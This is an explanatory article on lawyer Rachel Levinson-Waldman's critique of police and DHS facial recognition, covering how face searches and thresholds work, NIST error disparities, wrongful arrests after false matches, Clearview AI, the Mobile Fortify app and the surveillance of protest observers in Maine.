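# Rachel Levinson-Waldman on facial recognition by police and federal agencies

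## Her work on facial recognition and how a face search is made

Rachel Levinson-Waldman is a lawyer who directs the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. She works on government surveillance, including facial recognition, the use of software to identify people from images of their faces. According to *Rachel Levinson-Waldman*, her author page at the national security law site Just Security, she was a trial attorney in the housing section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division from 2003 to 2006 and in-house counsel to the American Association of University Professors from 2006 to 2011. Her biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute, also titled *Rachel Levinson-Waldman*, lists subjects including police access to social media, predictive policing, body cameras, license plate readers and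 the federal government's collection of information about immigrants. In 2024 she held a fellowship at New Zealand's privacy regulator, where she studied that government's use of social media.

Much of her published work treats facial recognition as one tool among several, or doesn't mention it. The Brennan Center's *Rachel Levinson-Waldman* names three law review articles and five reports or white papers, the latest from 2019. Three of the eight concern social media, and none has facial recognition in its title. Readers have to piece together her position on the technology from broader arguments in a 2017 law review article, a 2025 Brennan Center report she wrote with Ivey Dyson, and a few interviews from 2026.

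In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an article in the *Emory Law Journal*, Levinson-Waldman (2017) asked when police surveillance in public places becomes a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches. She proposed six factors for courts to weigh. She noted that police by then had devices like those in the 2002 film *Minority Report*, including facial recognition scanners, drones and vehicle trackers. She reviewed the technology and case law for seven kinds of tool, including biometric identification (recognising people by bodily traits such as the face).

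The underlying argument is about cost. Watching someone used to mean paying officers to follow them, so police departments had to choose whom to watch. Levinson-Waldman uses the term "structural privacy" for the protection this gave people. It came from the practical difficulty of watching many people for a long time, not from a legislature or court. Cheap digital tracking removes that difficulty, so people lose the protection without anyone having voted to end it.

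Levinson-Waldman was still making this case nine years later. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) covers real-time crime centers, where police view camera feeds, license plate readers and other data on one display. She told NPR that stakeouts and physical tailing had carried an "organic friction", and that investigating people gets easier and easier as that friction disappears. She was not talking about facial recognition, but her point applies to it fairly easily. To identify a stranger in a photograph, a detective once had to show it to witnesses or get a newspaper to print it, whereas a face search can produce a name in seconds.

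Police officers told NPR that friction also slows down good police work. A lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, credited crime-center software with helping to find a man who had shot an officer, and a police official in Montgomery County, Maryland, said that officers look only at people who are committing crimes. The point about friction seems right, because it hinders the search for a gunman as much as the tracking of a protester, whether or not the police have a good reason. Levinson-Waldman's wording allows for this, since she described friction as operating in addition to a "criminal predicate", meaning a factual ground for suspecting a crime. The Maryland official's assurance is weaker because it describes how officers behave now, while Levinson-Waldman worries about what would still restrain them if they behaved differently.

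*The Dangers of Unregulated AI in Policing*, her report with Dyson, covers artificial intelligence in American policing more broadly. According to a short teaching note, *Levinson-Waldman & Dyson’s “The Dangers of Unregulated AI in Policing”*, Levinson-Waldman and Dyson review the history and current uses of these tools, including prediction and social media analysis. They argue that AI magnifies bias and inaccuracy and encourages police to collect data in bulk, while departments lack settled and consistent standards. They also think current uses are likely to raise problems under the Fourth Amendment and the First, which protects speech and assembly, and that courts and legislatures have not fully addressed these problems.

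"Unregulated" describes the country as a whole better than it describes some states. In *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, published by the news service Stateline in June 2026, Watford reported that more than a dozen states have passed laws on facial recognition, drones, license plate readers or similar tools, though no consistent national framework exists. The report's two main complaints are also somewhat in tension when applied to faces. A more accurate algorithm would partly address the complaint about inaccuracy but not the one about bulk collection. It might even make that problem worse, because a system that identifies people reliably is better for tracking them.

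Her other remarks from 2026 are brief. In Watford's story, she commented on police AI in general, saying that AI tools could "supercharge" surveillance and enforcement. In February, she joined Sheera Frenkel, a technology reporter at The New York Times, on KQED's radio discussion *Federal Agents Deploy High Tech to Track Protesters*. Levinson-Waldman spoke about the right to watch and record officers in public, while Frenkel said that the error rates of Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning phone app that immigration agents use, were unknown.

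The more direct statements about facial recognition come from elsewhere in her institution, the Brennan Center. An unsigned Brennan Center position describes the technology as more error-prone for people of color. Laura Hecht-Felella, who was a colleague there, addressed facial recognition specifically in *Testimony Before New York City Council Committees* (2019). Neither statement is Levinson-Waldman's, though she may well agree with both.

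### From photograph to candidate list

A facial recognition search starts from a probe image, a photo of someone whose name the police do not know. It might be a frame from a shop's security camera, a picture from social media or a snapshot an officer takes in the street. Software finds the face in the image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that stands for the face. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026), on a building in Spokane that scans everyone who walks in, describes how the software measures the distance between the eyes, the width of the lips and the tilt of the brow and turns them into "a unique string of code". *Facing the Future of Surveillance* (2019), by a task force at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, describes the process similarly and calls the result a "face print".

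Both accounts simplify, and the word "unique" is misleading. Two photos of the same man produce two different templates, so the software cannot look up a face the way one looks up a license plate. It can only measure how close two templates are. The accounts also simplify what the numbers in a template represent, though this matters less. Current systems mostly use neural networks, which learn what to measure by training on very large numbers of photos, and few of the resulting numbers correspond to a simple feature like the width of a lip.

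The result of that measurement is a similarity score. If a and b are two templates, each perhaps a few hundred numbers long, a common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software compares the probe image with each photo in the gallery, the collection of stored photos, and ranks the photos from highest score to lowest. POGO's task force reported in 2019 that Pennsylvania's gallery held over 34 million driver's license photos, that Florida's held over 45 million license photos and mugshots, and that an FBI unit could search hundreds of millions of images. Roughly half of American adults had a photo in a gallery that police could search. The company Clearview AI has since offered searches of billions of photos from the internet.

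Someone then has to set a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blurred frame from a shop camera scores 0.82 against the right man's license photo, and 0.86, 0.84 and 0.79 against three strangers who look like him. With the threshold at 0.90, the search returns nobody, and the police miss a man who was in the gallery. At 0.80 it returns him in third place, behind two strangers. At 0.75 it returns all four. Lowering the threshold can only add faces to the result, so it reduces the risk of missing the right person but increases the risk of false matches. Raising it does the opposite. In this example no threshold returns the right man alone, because two strangers outscore him. Only a clearer probe image or a better algorithm could change that. POGO's task force, of which Levinson-Waldman was not a listed member, named camera resolution, distance,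 lighting and angle among the factors that affect accuracy.

Some investigative systems set no threshold, or a very low one, and return a fixed number of the top-scoring faces. Such a search always returns someone, so if the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, every face it returns belongs to someone else.

The search returns a list of candidates ranked by score, and a human reviewer is then supposed to compare the faces and decide whether any of them is worth passing on as a lead. The task force warned that police sometimes think a match is definitive when it is only probable. A score of 0.86 does not mean an 86 percent chance that the two photos show the same person. That chance also depends on how likely the person was to be in the gallery and on how many lookalikes a gallery of that size contains. The reviewer's job is also hard because the software has picked out of millions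 of faces the strangers who most resemble the suspect.

### Verification, searches and live scanning

Face verification uses much the same software, but only to check whether two photos show the same person. For example, when a traveller holds up a passport, a camera takes their picture and the system compares it with the passport photo. POGO's task force, which calls this "face matching", thought it posed far less risk to privacy than a search that can pick one person out of millions.

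It also produces far fewer false matches, for a reason that is plain arithmetic. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. The expected number of false matches is that rate multiplied by the number of comparisons:

| Use | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying one traveller against one passport | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Searching one probe image against 10 million photos | 10 million | 10 |
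| Scanning 50,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 | 50 million | 50 |

The figures are illustrative, and an agency can reduce the lower two by raising the threshold, though it will then miss more matches. But they show why an algorithm's good record in verification is a poor guide to how it will do in a search. Official descriptions can confuse the two. Department of Homeland Security records describe Mobile Fortify as a way to "determine or verify" who people are, yet the app does not verify identities, according to WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*.

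Live scanning, in the bottom row of the table, differs from the usual police search in who gets scanned. POGO's task force sorted police uses into four groups. In the first three, police have already singled out a person, who may be someone they have arrested, someone they have stopped on patrol, or an unknown suspect in an image from an investigation. In the fourth, real-time surveillance, software compares every face in a video feed with a watchlist. The task force described a test in Orlando, Florida, where police loaded photos of officer volunteers into Amazon's Rekognition system, which compared them with faces from eight live video streams and was supposed to alert officers to a match. Lazzaro (2025) noted in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* that British police have tried live scanning in public areas. Live scanning needs more computing power than a single search,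 and the images tend to be worse because people in a moving crowd do not pose for the camera.

Live and later use of face recognition are not sharply distinct. Watford's story opens with a protest recorded by a drone and traffic cameras, and with software that can go through hours of such footage in minutes, long after the march is over. If police ran every face in that recording against a license gallery the next morning, they would get much the same list of names as from a live system, losing only the chance to stop people on the spot.

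Levinson-Waldman's concerns are about searches, whether done live or later, and hardly at all about verification, which does not help police pick a stranger out of a crowd. Her argument about cost applies most strongly to live scanning and the bulk search of recorded footage, where one more face costs the police almost nothing. The argument about inaccuracy in her report with Dyson applies equally to the ordinary investigative search, where a single false match may send officers to the wrong door. This sorting is inferred from her arguments. She does not set it out in her quoted remarks of 2026, which do not mention thresholds, candidate lists or the difference between a search and verification. The street scans discussed on the KQED program are hard to place in any such scheme, because an agent with a phone scans one person at a time, as in an ordinary patrol stop, but that person may be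 an observer whom nobody suspects of a crime.

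## Misidentification, racial disparities and wrongful arrests

The argument from error has four steps, which come from different texts:

1. Face searches produce false matches. Levinson-Waldman and Dyson make a broader claim, that AI in policing magnifies inaccuracies, according to the teaching note *Levinson-Waldman & Dyson’s “The Dangers of Unregulated AI in Policing”*.
2. The errors fall more heavily on people of color. The Brennan Center makes this claim about facial recognition by name.
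3. Officers treat a match as stronger evidence than it is. Washington Post reporters found signs of this among some officers, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025).
4. Police therefore arrest innocent people. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, an April 2026 article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argue this from named cases.

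Only the claims about error and race come from Levinson-Waldman or her institution. The Brennan Center's statement and her quoted 2026 remarks don't cover how officers treat a match or mention a wrongful arrest. The conclusion depends on both, so her case here relies on other people's evidence.

### What NIST has measured

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition algorithms submitted by companies and universities. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported NIST's large study of differences between demographic groups. The researchers ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, the researchers had only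 country of birth, which they used as a rough substitute.

They found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate at which algorithms missed a true match varied much less, usually by a factor below 3. On the immigration application photos, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, they were most common for American Indians, and rates were also raised for Black and Asian people. False matches were more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. However, several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, and a few very accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false matches.

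Leading algorithms are now "very accurate" but generally still have different error rates for different demographic groups, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). NIST built a gallery of about 350,000 people in eight groups, by sex and region of birth. It set each algorithm's threshold so that searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery would return a false match in about two of every 1,000 searches. At that threshold, NIST's examples include a false match rate about 19 times as high for West African women and one about 200 times as high for East Asian women. In some other results from the same test, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

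Part of the gap arises because the gallery held about 94,000 East Asian women and only 11,000 West African women, which gave an East Asian woman far more potential lookalikes. When NIST adjusts for this, the false match rate for West African women is about 4 times that for Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another. The Brennan Center's sentence is therefore still a fair description of most algorithms, but a police department runs one algorithm and could choose one to which the sentence barely applies.

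### Why a low average does not settle it

At the illustrative rate used earlier, one false match per million comparisons, a search of 10 million photos yields about ten. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the general formula. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and N is the number of photos in the gallery, the chance that a search for someone who is not there returns at least one false match is

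1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With the numbers above, that chance is over 99.99 percent. When N × f is small, the chance is roughly N × f, so a gallery ten times larger makes a false match about ten times as likely. Some search algorithms keep their false match rate roughly constant as the gallery grows, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

An average error rate also hides which groups the errors affect. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If an agency runs 1,000 searches for women and 1,000 for men, none of whom are in the gallery, it should expect about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men, so women would receive 96 percent of the false matches despite being a fifth of the gallery.

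Critics of the technology tend to leave out that these rates assume a threshold, and police have often searched without one, taking a fixed number of candidates instead. Grother and colleagues wrote that group differences in the algorithm's false matches are "immaterial" in such searches, because what matters is how the human reviewer responds to the list. So a hundredfold gap in NIST's tables does not mean a hundredfold gap in wrongful arrests. The gap could still matter indirectly. If an algorithm is poor at telling the members of some group apart, strangers from that group will get higher scores, and an officer may find a high score persuasive. This effect is an inference, and NIST's tests do not measure it.

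### Who police search for and whose photos they store

An algorithm with equal error rates across groups can still produce unequal results, because the number of false matches also depends on who gets searched and who is in the gallery. NIST expresses the expected number of false matches as the product of those two factors and how often the algorithm confuses people.

In a hypothetical city with 200,000 Black residents and 800,000 white residents, the police gallery holds 50,000 photos of each group, and police run 500 searches for people in each. The algorithm confuses two people of the same race once in a million comparisons, at the same rate for both races, and never confuses people of different races. Each group can then expect 25 false matches. Because the Black population is a quarter the size of the white population, a Black resident's risk of a false match is four times as high.

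Something like this probably happens in real cities. Fortune cites a 2020 ACLU study which found that Black people are more likely than white people to be arrested for minor crimes, and so more likely to be in the mugshot databases that police search. The study also found that police put surveillance cameras disproportionately in Black and brown neighborhoods. A better algorithm would reduce the number of false matches in the invented city without changing the four-to-one ratio.

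Researchers writing in Scientific American found that police agencies that use facial recognition disproportionately arrest Black people. They blame a shortage of Black faces in training data, officers' belief that the software is infallible, and officers' own biases. Research on arrests can't yet separate these causes. The finding fits the Brennan Center's warning about automated inequality, but departments that buy the technology may differ from others in ways that also affect their arrests. The finding also concerns arrests in general, most of which presumably don't involve a false match.

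### Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020

In January 2020 Detroit police phoned Robert Williams, a Black man, and told him to turn himself in on a shoplifting charge. He later told a congressional subcommittee that he had assumed it was a prank. Police then arrested him at his house in front of his wife and children and held him for 30 hours (Ford 2021). The evidence was a surveillance photo of someone else. Williams held it up to his face and told the officers, "I hope you don't think all Black people look alike."

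The thief had taken watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. State police searched a frame from the shop's security video against their gallery, and the candidates included an old driver's license photo of Williams. Detroit police put his picture in a six-photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the same video, so she could say only that Williams looked like the man in it, and the software had already returned his photo because of that resemblance.

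Wessler (2024) uses the case in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* to explain why extra steps like this can make matters worse. A lineup is meant to test a suspicion based on other evidence, such as a fingerprint or a tip. After a face search, the suspect is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, and the people in the filler photos usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who picks the closest face will therefore pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

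### Trevis Williams, New York, 2025

Five years later the same thing happened in New York, this time with a witness who had seen the offender in person. In February 2025 a delivery man exposed himself to a woman at Union Square in Manhattan. A detective sent surveillance video to the New York Police Department's Facial Identification Section, which reported no match. A few hours later the detective recorded a possible match from another team, the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate.

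The match was Trevis Williams, a Black man. Police had photographed him a week before the incident in a misdemeanor assault case that was later dismissed. The search result carried a note that it was not probable cause, the level of evidence that US law requires for an arrest. Investigators then showed the victim photos of six Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and she chose Williams, as PetaPixel's *Police Arrest Impossible Suspect After Facial Recognition Blunder* (2025) reports.

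Police arrested Williams in April. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted, and he spent two days in jail, according to Cranmore (2025), in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*. He was driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn at the time of the incident, says S.T.O.P. (2025), a New York privacy group. When he told a detective that the man in the picture wasn't him, the detective replied, "Of course you're going to say that wasn't you." Police charged him the next day without checking his alibi with his employer, according to K97 FM's *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed After NYPD Facial Recognition Error* (2025). They also didn't ask Amazon who had made the delivery, though the company told Atlanta Black Star (2025) that it would have cooperated. Prosecutors dropped the case in July. By then his application to become a correctional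 officer had stalled.

The Facial Identification Section correctly reported "no match", at least about Williams, but the detective acted on the other unit's search, which gave a name. Legal Aid Society lawyers do not know how that unit got a different result. It may have searched photos outside the department's own gallery, which policy forbids without special approval, or it may have changed something about the search. Lowering the threshold would be enough to produce a different result.

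The lineup could not have revealed the error, because the man was eight inches too tall and headshots don't show height. Police could have caught it by comparing him with the victim's description, which they had before the arrest and needed no technical skill to use.

### How many wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after a false match. Kimberlee Williams, the latest addition to the list, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on an email list for police and private investigators had run the suspect's image through a face search and sent back her name. A bank investigator passed the name to police in three counties but told two of the departments only that someone had "recognized" her, so those two could not know from the bank that software was the source. The detectives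 compared the photos by eye and thought the two women looked alike.

Other counts differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon, who is white, the fifteenth, although the ACLU's 14 already included him. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* mentions a further case, that of a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail.

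Yu and Wessler say that wrongful arrests are increasing, but their list gives weak support for that, with between one and three arrests in every year from 2019 to 2025. The number of publicly known cases has clearly grown, but cases can take years to surface, as with Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in 2021. The true number is probably higher than 14, since people can't report a false match that nobody told them about, and Maryland police did not mention the face search when they applied for a warrant.

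None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody has published the total number of searches. Fourteen wrongful arrests would be one in 10,000 if police had run 140,000 searches, and one in a million if they had run 14 million. The New York police department does not track how often its searches lead to mistaken arrests, according to ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image*. In *Written Statement*, testimony on federal use from the Policing Project at New York University, Kinsey argues that no one can judge either the harms or the benefits to public safety without real-world testing and openness.

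Seven of the eight people in the Post's investigation were Black, far above the Black share of the US population. But these cases came to light through lawyers and reporters, so they are not a random sample, and the racial pattern would look much the same whether the algorithm, the gallery or the officers caused it.

### The reply from accuracy and human review

Supporters of police use can argue that the software is now better than its reputation. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest search test. Biometric Update notes that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups. In one of Grother's demonstrations, algorithms searching images of 12 million people ranked a 2004 portrait of him first, even when the probe image was a 2014 photo in full profile.

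Supporters also say police never arrest anyone on a match alone. After the Trevis Williams case, a New York police spokesman said the department "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using facial recognition technology". He said police had based this arrest on the victim's identification, Williams's employment by Amazon and questioning.

The claim about accuracy is true under certain conditions. Grother says that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the gallery, the stored photo is not too old, and the probe image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. An investigator with an unknown face can't know whether the person is in the gallery. Security camera images are often too poor, and very low resolution can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a 32 by 24 pixel image that gets a high score against a photo of someone else. Whether poor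 images widen or narrow the gap between groups depends on the algorithm, and NIST says that researchers don't yet fully understand this. Good images don't close the gap, because false matches come mainly from real similarity between faces, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains, and occur even in pristine photos.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because people are worse than the software at comparing strangers' faces. Grother calls algorithms "far superior" at this, especially when the reviewer is tired, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar demographic group. He thinks people may do better at ruling someone out from a small feature that appears in only one of the photos. But Detroit police missed even a large difference when they arrested Michael Oliver in 2019. Unlike the suspect in the photo, he had tattoos covering both arms.

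The New York policy forbids an arrest based on a match alone, and the department says officers followed it. The victim's identification counted as separate evidence, even though the face she picked came from the search. The same thing happened to Dillon. Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* reports that a witness picked him from a lineup two months after a search returned a "93% match". Requiring more evidence than a match does little if a witness's judgment that the suspect looks like the offender is enough. In these cases, the useful checks were facts unrelated to facial appearance, such as a man's height, the name of the driver on a delivery route, or the state a woman was living in at the time.

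## Identifying protesters: Clearview AI, Mobile Fortify and the First Amendment

Levinson-Waldman's First Amendment argument is about people whom the government has identified correctly and who have broken no law. A face search that never made a mistake would have kept Robert Williams and Trevis Williams out of jail, but it would also let police correctly identify everyone in a photograph of a demonstration, and people who expect that may stay home.

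She made the argument on KQED on February 4, 2026, as protests over immigration agents' use of deadly force in Minneapolis were spreading across the country. The host asked about Nicole Cleland, a Minneapolis woman who had been following agents in her car and blowing a whistle to warn neighbors. Levinson-Waldman said Cleland had done nothing illegal and nothing that could justify putting her on a list of domestic terrorists. She said observing and protesting are "squarely protected by the First Amendment". People in public may watch officers at work there, photograph them and "largely" record them, she said, but must keep an appropriate distance and not interfere with legitimate law enforcement. She objected to the government threatening to put people in a database of supposed domestic terrorists "on the basis of lawful activity", and connected those threats to memos that President Trump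 and Attorney General Pam Bondi had issued in the previous months.

None of this is specific to facial recognition. Frenkel, who made the remarks about accuracy on the program, also told Cleland's story. One day in January, Cleland was following an agent when he pulled over, walked up to her, called her by her first name and warned that he would arrest her if she kept following him. A few days later she learned by email, with no reason given, that she had lost TSA PreCheck, which speeds travellers through airport security. Cleland doesn't know whether the agent got her name from a face search or a license plate reader. She was driving her own car, so the plate would have been enough.

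Her account of the right to record matches the case law in at least one part of the country. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) quotes the regional appeals court, which has called filming officers in public "a basic, vital, and well-established liberty". The appeals court allows an exception where an officer can reasonably conclude that the filming is interfering, or is about to interfere, with his duties.

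The law is less settled on whether officers may record the people recording them. When Colleen Fagan, an observer in South Portland, Maine, told an agent in January that she had a right to record in public, he answered, "Exactly, that's what we're doing." He had a point, since they could see each other's faces equally well in a parking lot, but Fagan can't search his face against government files or keep a record that a border officer will later see. When she asked why he was taking her information, he said the agents had "a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

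### Clearview AI

Clearview AI lets police find people whose photos aren't in any government gallery. According to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, the company claims to have more than 70 billion photos, including pictures it took from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and the payment app Venmo without consent. Someone who has never been arrested can turn up in a search because a friend posted a group photo.

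Clearview sells government agencies access to its service. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has been a customer for years, and Frenkel said that DHS long used the service for targeted investigations, such as those into child exploitation and trade in stolen artifacts. In September 2025 ICE signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, signed one for $225,000 in February 2026.

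Two of Levinson-Waldman's colleagues at the Brennan Center, Faiza Patel and Matthew Ruppert, analyzed the ICE contract in November 2025. They report that its purposes include investigating "assaults against law enforcement officers". They agree that the government must investigate violence against agents, but they worry about how ICE and its parent department define an assault. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had said that videotaping agents on operations was violence, and ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, had said that the agency would go after the "ringleaders" of protests and the money behind them. Patel and Ruppert also point out that ICE's investigators can request CBP's surveillance drones, which have repeatedly filmed protests, and that agents could run the footage through face recognition, though they don't cite a case in which ICE did so.

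New York police have already used Clearview on a protester through the fire department. The local news site THE CITY reported in July 2025 that a detective had obtained a Clearview search from a fire marshal, whose department had access to the service. The detective was trying to identify a student whom police suspected of throwing an object at a pro-Israel demonstrator during a 2024 protest at Columbia University. The search led to an arrest, and a judge later dismissed the case. The police department's policy barred officers from searching outside its own gallery, but it did little to stop them from asking another city agency to do so.

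### Mobile Fortify

An investigator using Clearview usually works at a desk and starts from an image. ICE and CBP agents have used Mobile Fortify since the spring of 2025 to identify people during encounters. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes how an agent points a phone at someone's face and the app returns biographical details and whether the person is under an order of removal. The app can also read fingerprints.

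The app searches CBP systems that include the Traveler Verification Service, which compares international travellers' faces with their documents. In the Maine lawsuit, observers suing DHS say the app searches about 200 million images, while Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind it hold more than 1.2 billion. Both could be right if the app searches only part of those databases. Either number is large enough for lookalikes to be a serious problem. According to the Maine complaint, DHS keeps every photo taken with the app, including those of US citizens, for 15 years, together with the location of the encounter.

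ICE apparently doesn't let people decline a scan, according to an internal DHS document that 404 Media, the news site where Cox works, reported on in October 2025. CBP's earlier rules for ports of entry let US citizens opt out if they could prove their identity with documents. Illinois and Chicago argue in a lawsuit that DHS abandoned such limits when it began using the technology on city streets, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

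The app has made mistakes, though nobody outside the government knows how often. According to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), an ICE official testified that photos of the same woman had returned two different identities, so at least one was wrong. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects that ICE nonetheless treats a match as conclusive proof of a person's immigration status. EPIC (2025) quotes the most recent DHS policy it knew of, which barred enforcement based solely on a face match. That policy may no longer apply, because DHS removed department-wide limits on facial recognition before the app was approved, according to a summary of reporting by WIRED.

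DHS has also extended this kind of search to local police through separate apps. 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants* describes one called Mobile Identify, which CBP released in November 2025. In June 2026 Cox revealed a DHS document about another, the ICE Task Force Module. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) explains that an officer scans the face of someone he has stopped, and the app compares it with more than 250 million government records, including visa photos. The app then shows either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person or a reference code the officer can use to get more information from ICE. DHS keeps these photos for 15 years too.

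The app's likely users are officers in about 1,300 agencies that have agreed to make immigration arrests during ordinary police work. According to the document, the app launched in September 2025, so some officers have probably used it for more than a year. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project told NPR that she could not tell whether an officer needs a reason to stop someone before scanning them. The answer matters for protests because local police usually patrol them.

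ICE and CBP were still using Mobile Fortify in June 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the app is lawful. Illinois and Chicago sued in January, but their suit challenges the whole deployment of Border Patrol agents to the state (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*). On February 4, the day of the KQED interview, the DHS inspector general announced an audit of the department's biometric data. Auditors told CyberScoop they would look at the growing use of biometrics in immigration enforcement (*DHS privacy probe will focus on biometric tracking by ICE, OBIM*). They do not seem to have published any findings yet.

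### What happened to observers in Maine

The fullest evidence on what agents do with an observer's identity comes from the lawsuit that Fagan and Elinor Hilton filed in February 2026. They sued after agents filmed their faces and told them that they were, or would soon be, on a domestic terrorism list. The government answered that these were "empty threats" that broke department policy, and that ICE had searched its databases and found neither woman.

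In March the judge declined to issue an emergency order. He thought the two observers' accounts were detailed and credible but didn't prove a policy, and he had no evidence that the alleged database existed. He also noted that the government had avoided directly denying its existence. The plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that they didn't know whether agents had run either woman's face through Mobile Fortify.

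The plaintiffs learned more once they could question agents and see internal messages. *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed in October by lawyers including the nonprofit Protect Democracy, describes the evidence. According to the motion, one agent created a record on another Maine resident, Carlyn Williams, in an investigative database, and tried but failed to create one on Hilton. Agents also led observers to the observers' own homes, and when one team reported doing something similar, the command center replied, "Take em home." A witness speaking for the department testified that agents are allowed to do this, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.

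This is one side's summary of the evidence, and it covers only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the government's claim in March that a few agents had acted against policy. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists filings through mid-October but no ruling on the motion.

Williams was not at the scene. Her spouse, Xenia Pantos, had been driving Williams's car to work and stopped for a few minutes to watch agents in Portland. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS phoned Williams and told her that people who did that sort of thing were being added to a terrorist watchlist. In March, when the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos's car, a border officer asked Williams to describe her own car and recite its plate number, according to NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026).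 Agents had apparently traced the car to its owner. A correct face match would have spared Williams, but it would have put Pantos on file for lawfully watching agents.

Both of them have stopped observing, and Hilton and Fagan either observe less or take precautions. This is evidence of deterrence, but it comes from plaintiffs who had each faced an explicit threat, so it can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of a scan. A scan won't deter people who don't notice it, at least until they hear that agents scan observers.

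The Maine cases also show that facial recognition is only part of the problem. License plates explain what happened to Williams and may explain what happened to Cleland. Without Mobile Fortify, DHS agents could still identify most observers who come by car. Face searches matter most for identifying people on foot, including nearly everyone at a march.

### Would a rule limited to suspected crimes be enough?

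Police have good reason to want these tools at protests. If someone in a crowd hits an officer and runs, a video may be the only lead, and the First Amendment doesn't protect assault. Police have arrested dozens of people at protests outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention center in Newark, New Jersey, and some face charges of assaulting federal officers. Levinson-Waldman's exception for interference would allow such investigations.

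DHS says it already stays within that line. Its formal policy forbids staff from targeting anyone for exercising First Amendment rights, and generally forbids keeping records of how citizens exercise them. In an April letter to members of Congress that NPR obtained, Lyons denied that ICE keeps a database of protesters and said it collects information at protests to identify people "reasonably believed to be involved in, or directly supporting" possible federal crimes. In May, ICE (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that it cannot add anyone to the government's terrorist watchlist on its own, because the FBI runs that process. The department also maintains its methods are constitutional.

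On paper, the government and Levinson-Waldman draw nearly the same line between lawful protest and crime, but in practice the rule depends on what officials count as a crime, and they define crime broadly. Noem's remark about videotaping is one example. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in June 2026 that the department had used facial recognition on people outside Delaney Hall, and warned that "if you verbally assault our officers" or attack them or their property, "we will find you, we will arrest you". But insulting an officer is mostly legal. The Supreme Court held in *Houston v. Hill* (1987) that the First Amendment protects a significant amount of verbal criticism of police. NPR reports that many prosecutions of activists for impeding agents have ended in dismissal or acquittal, which suggests that agents are often wrong about who has committed a crime.

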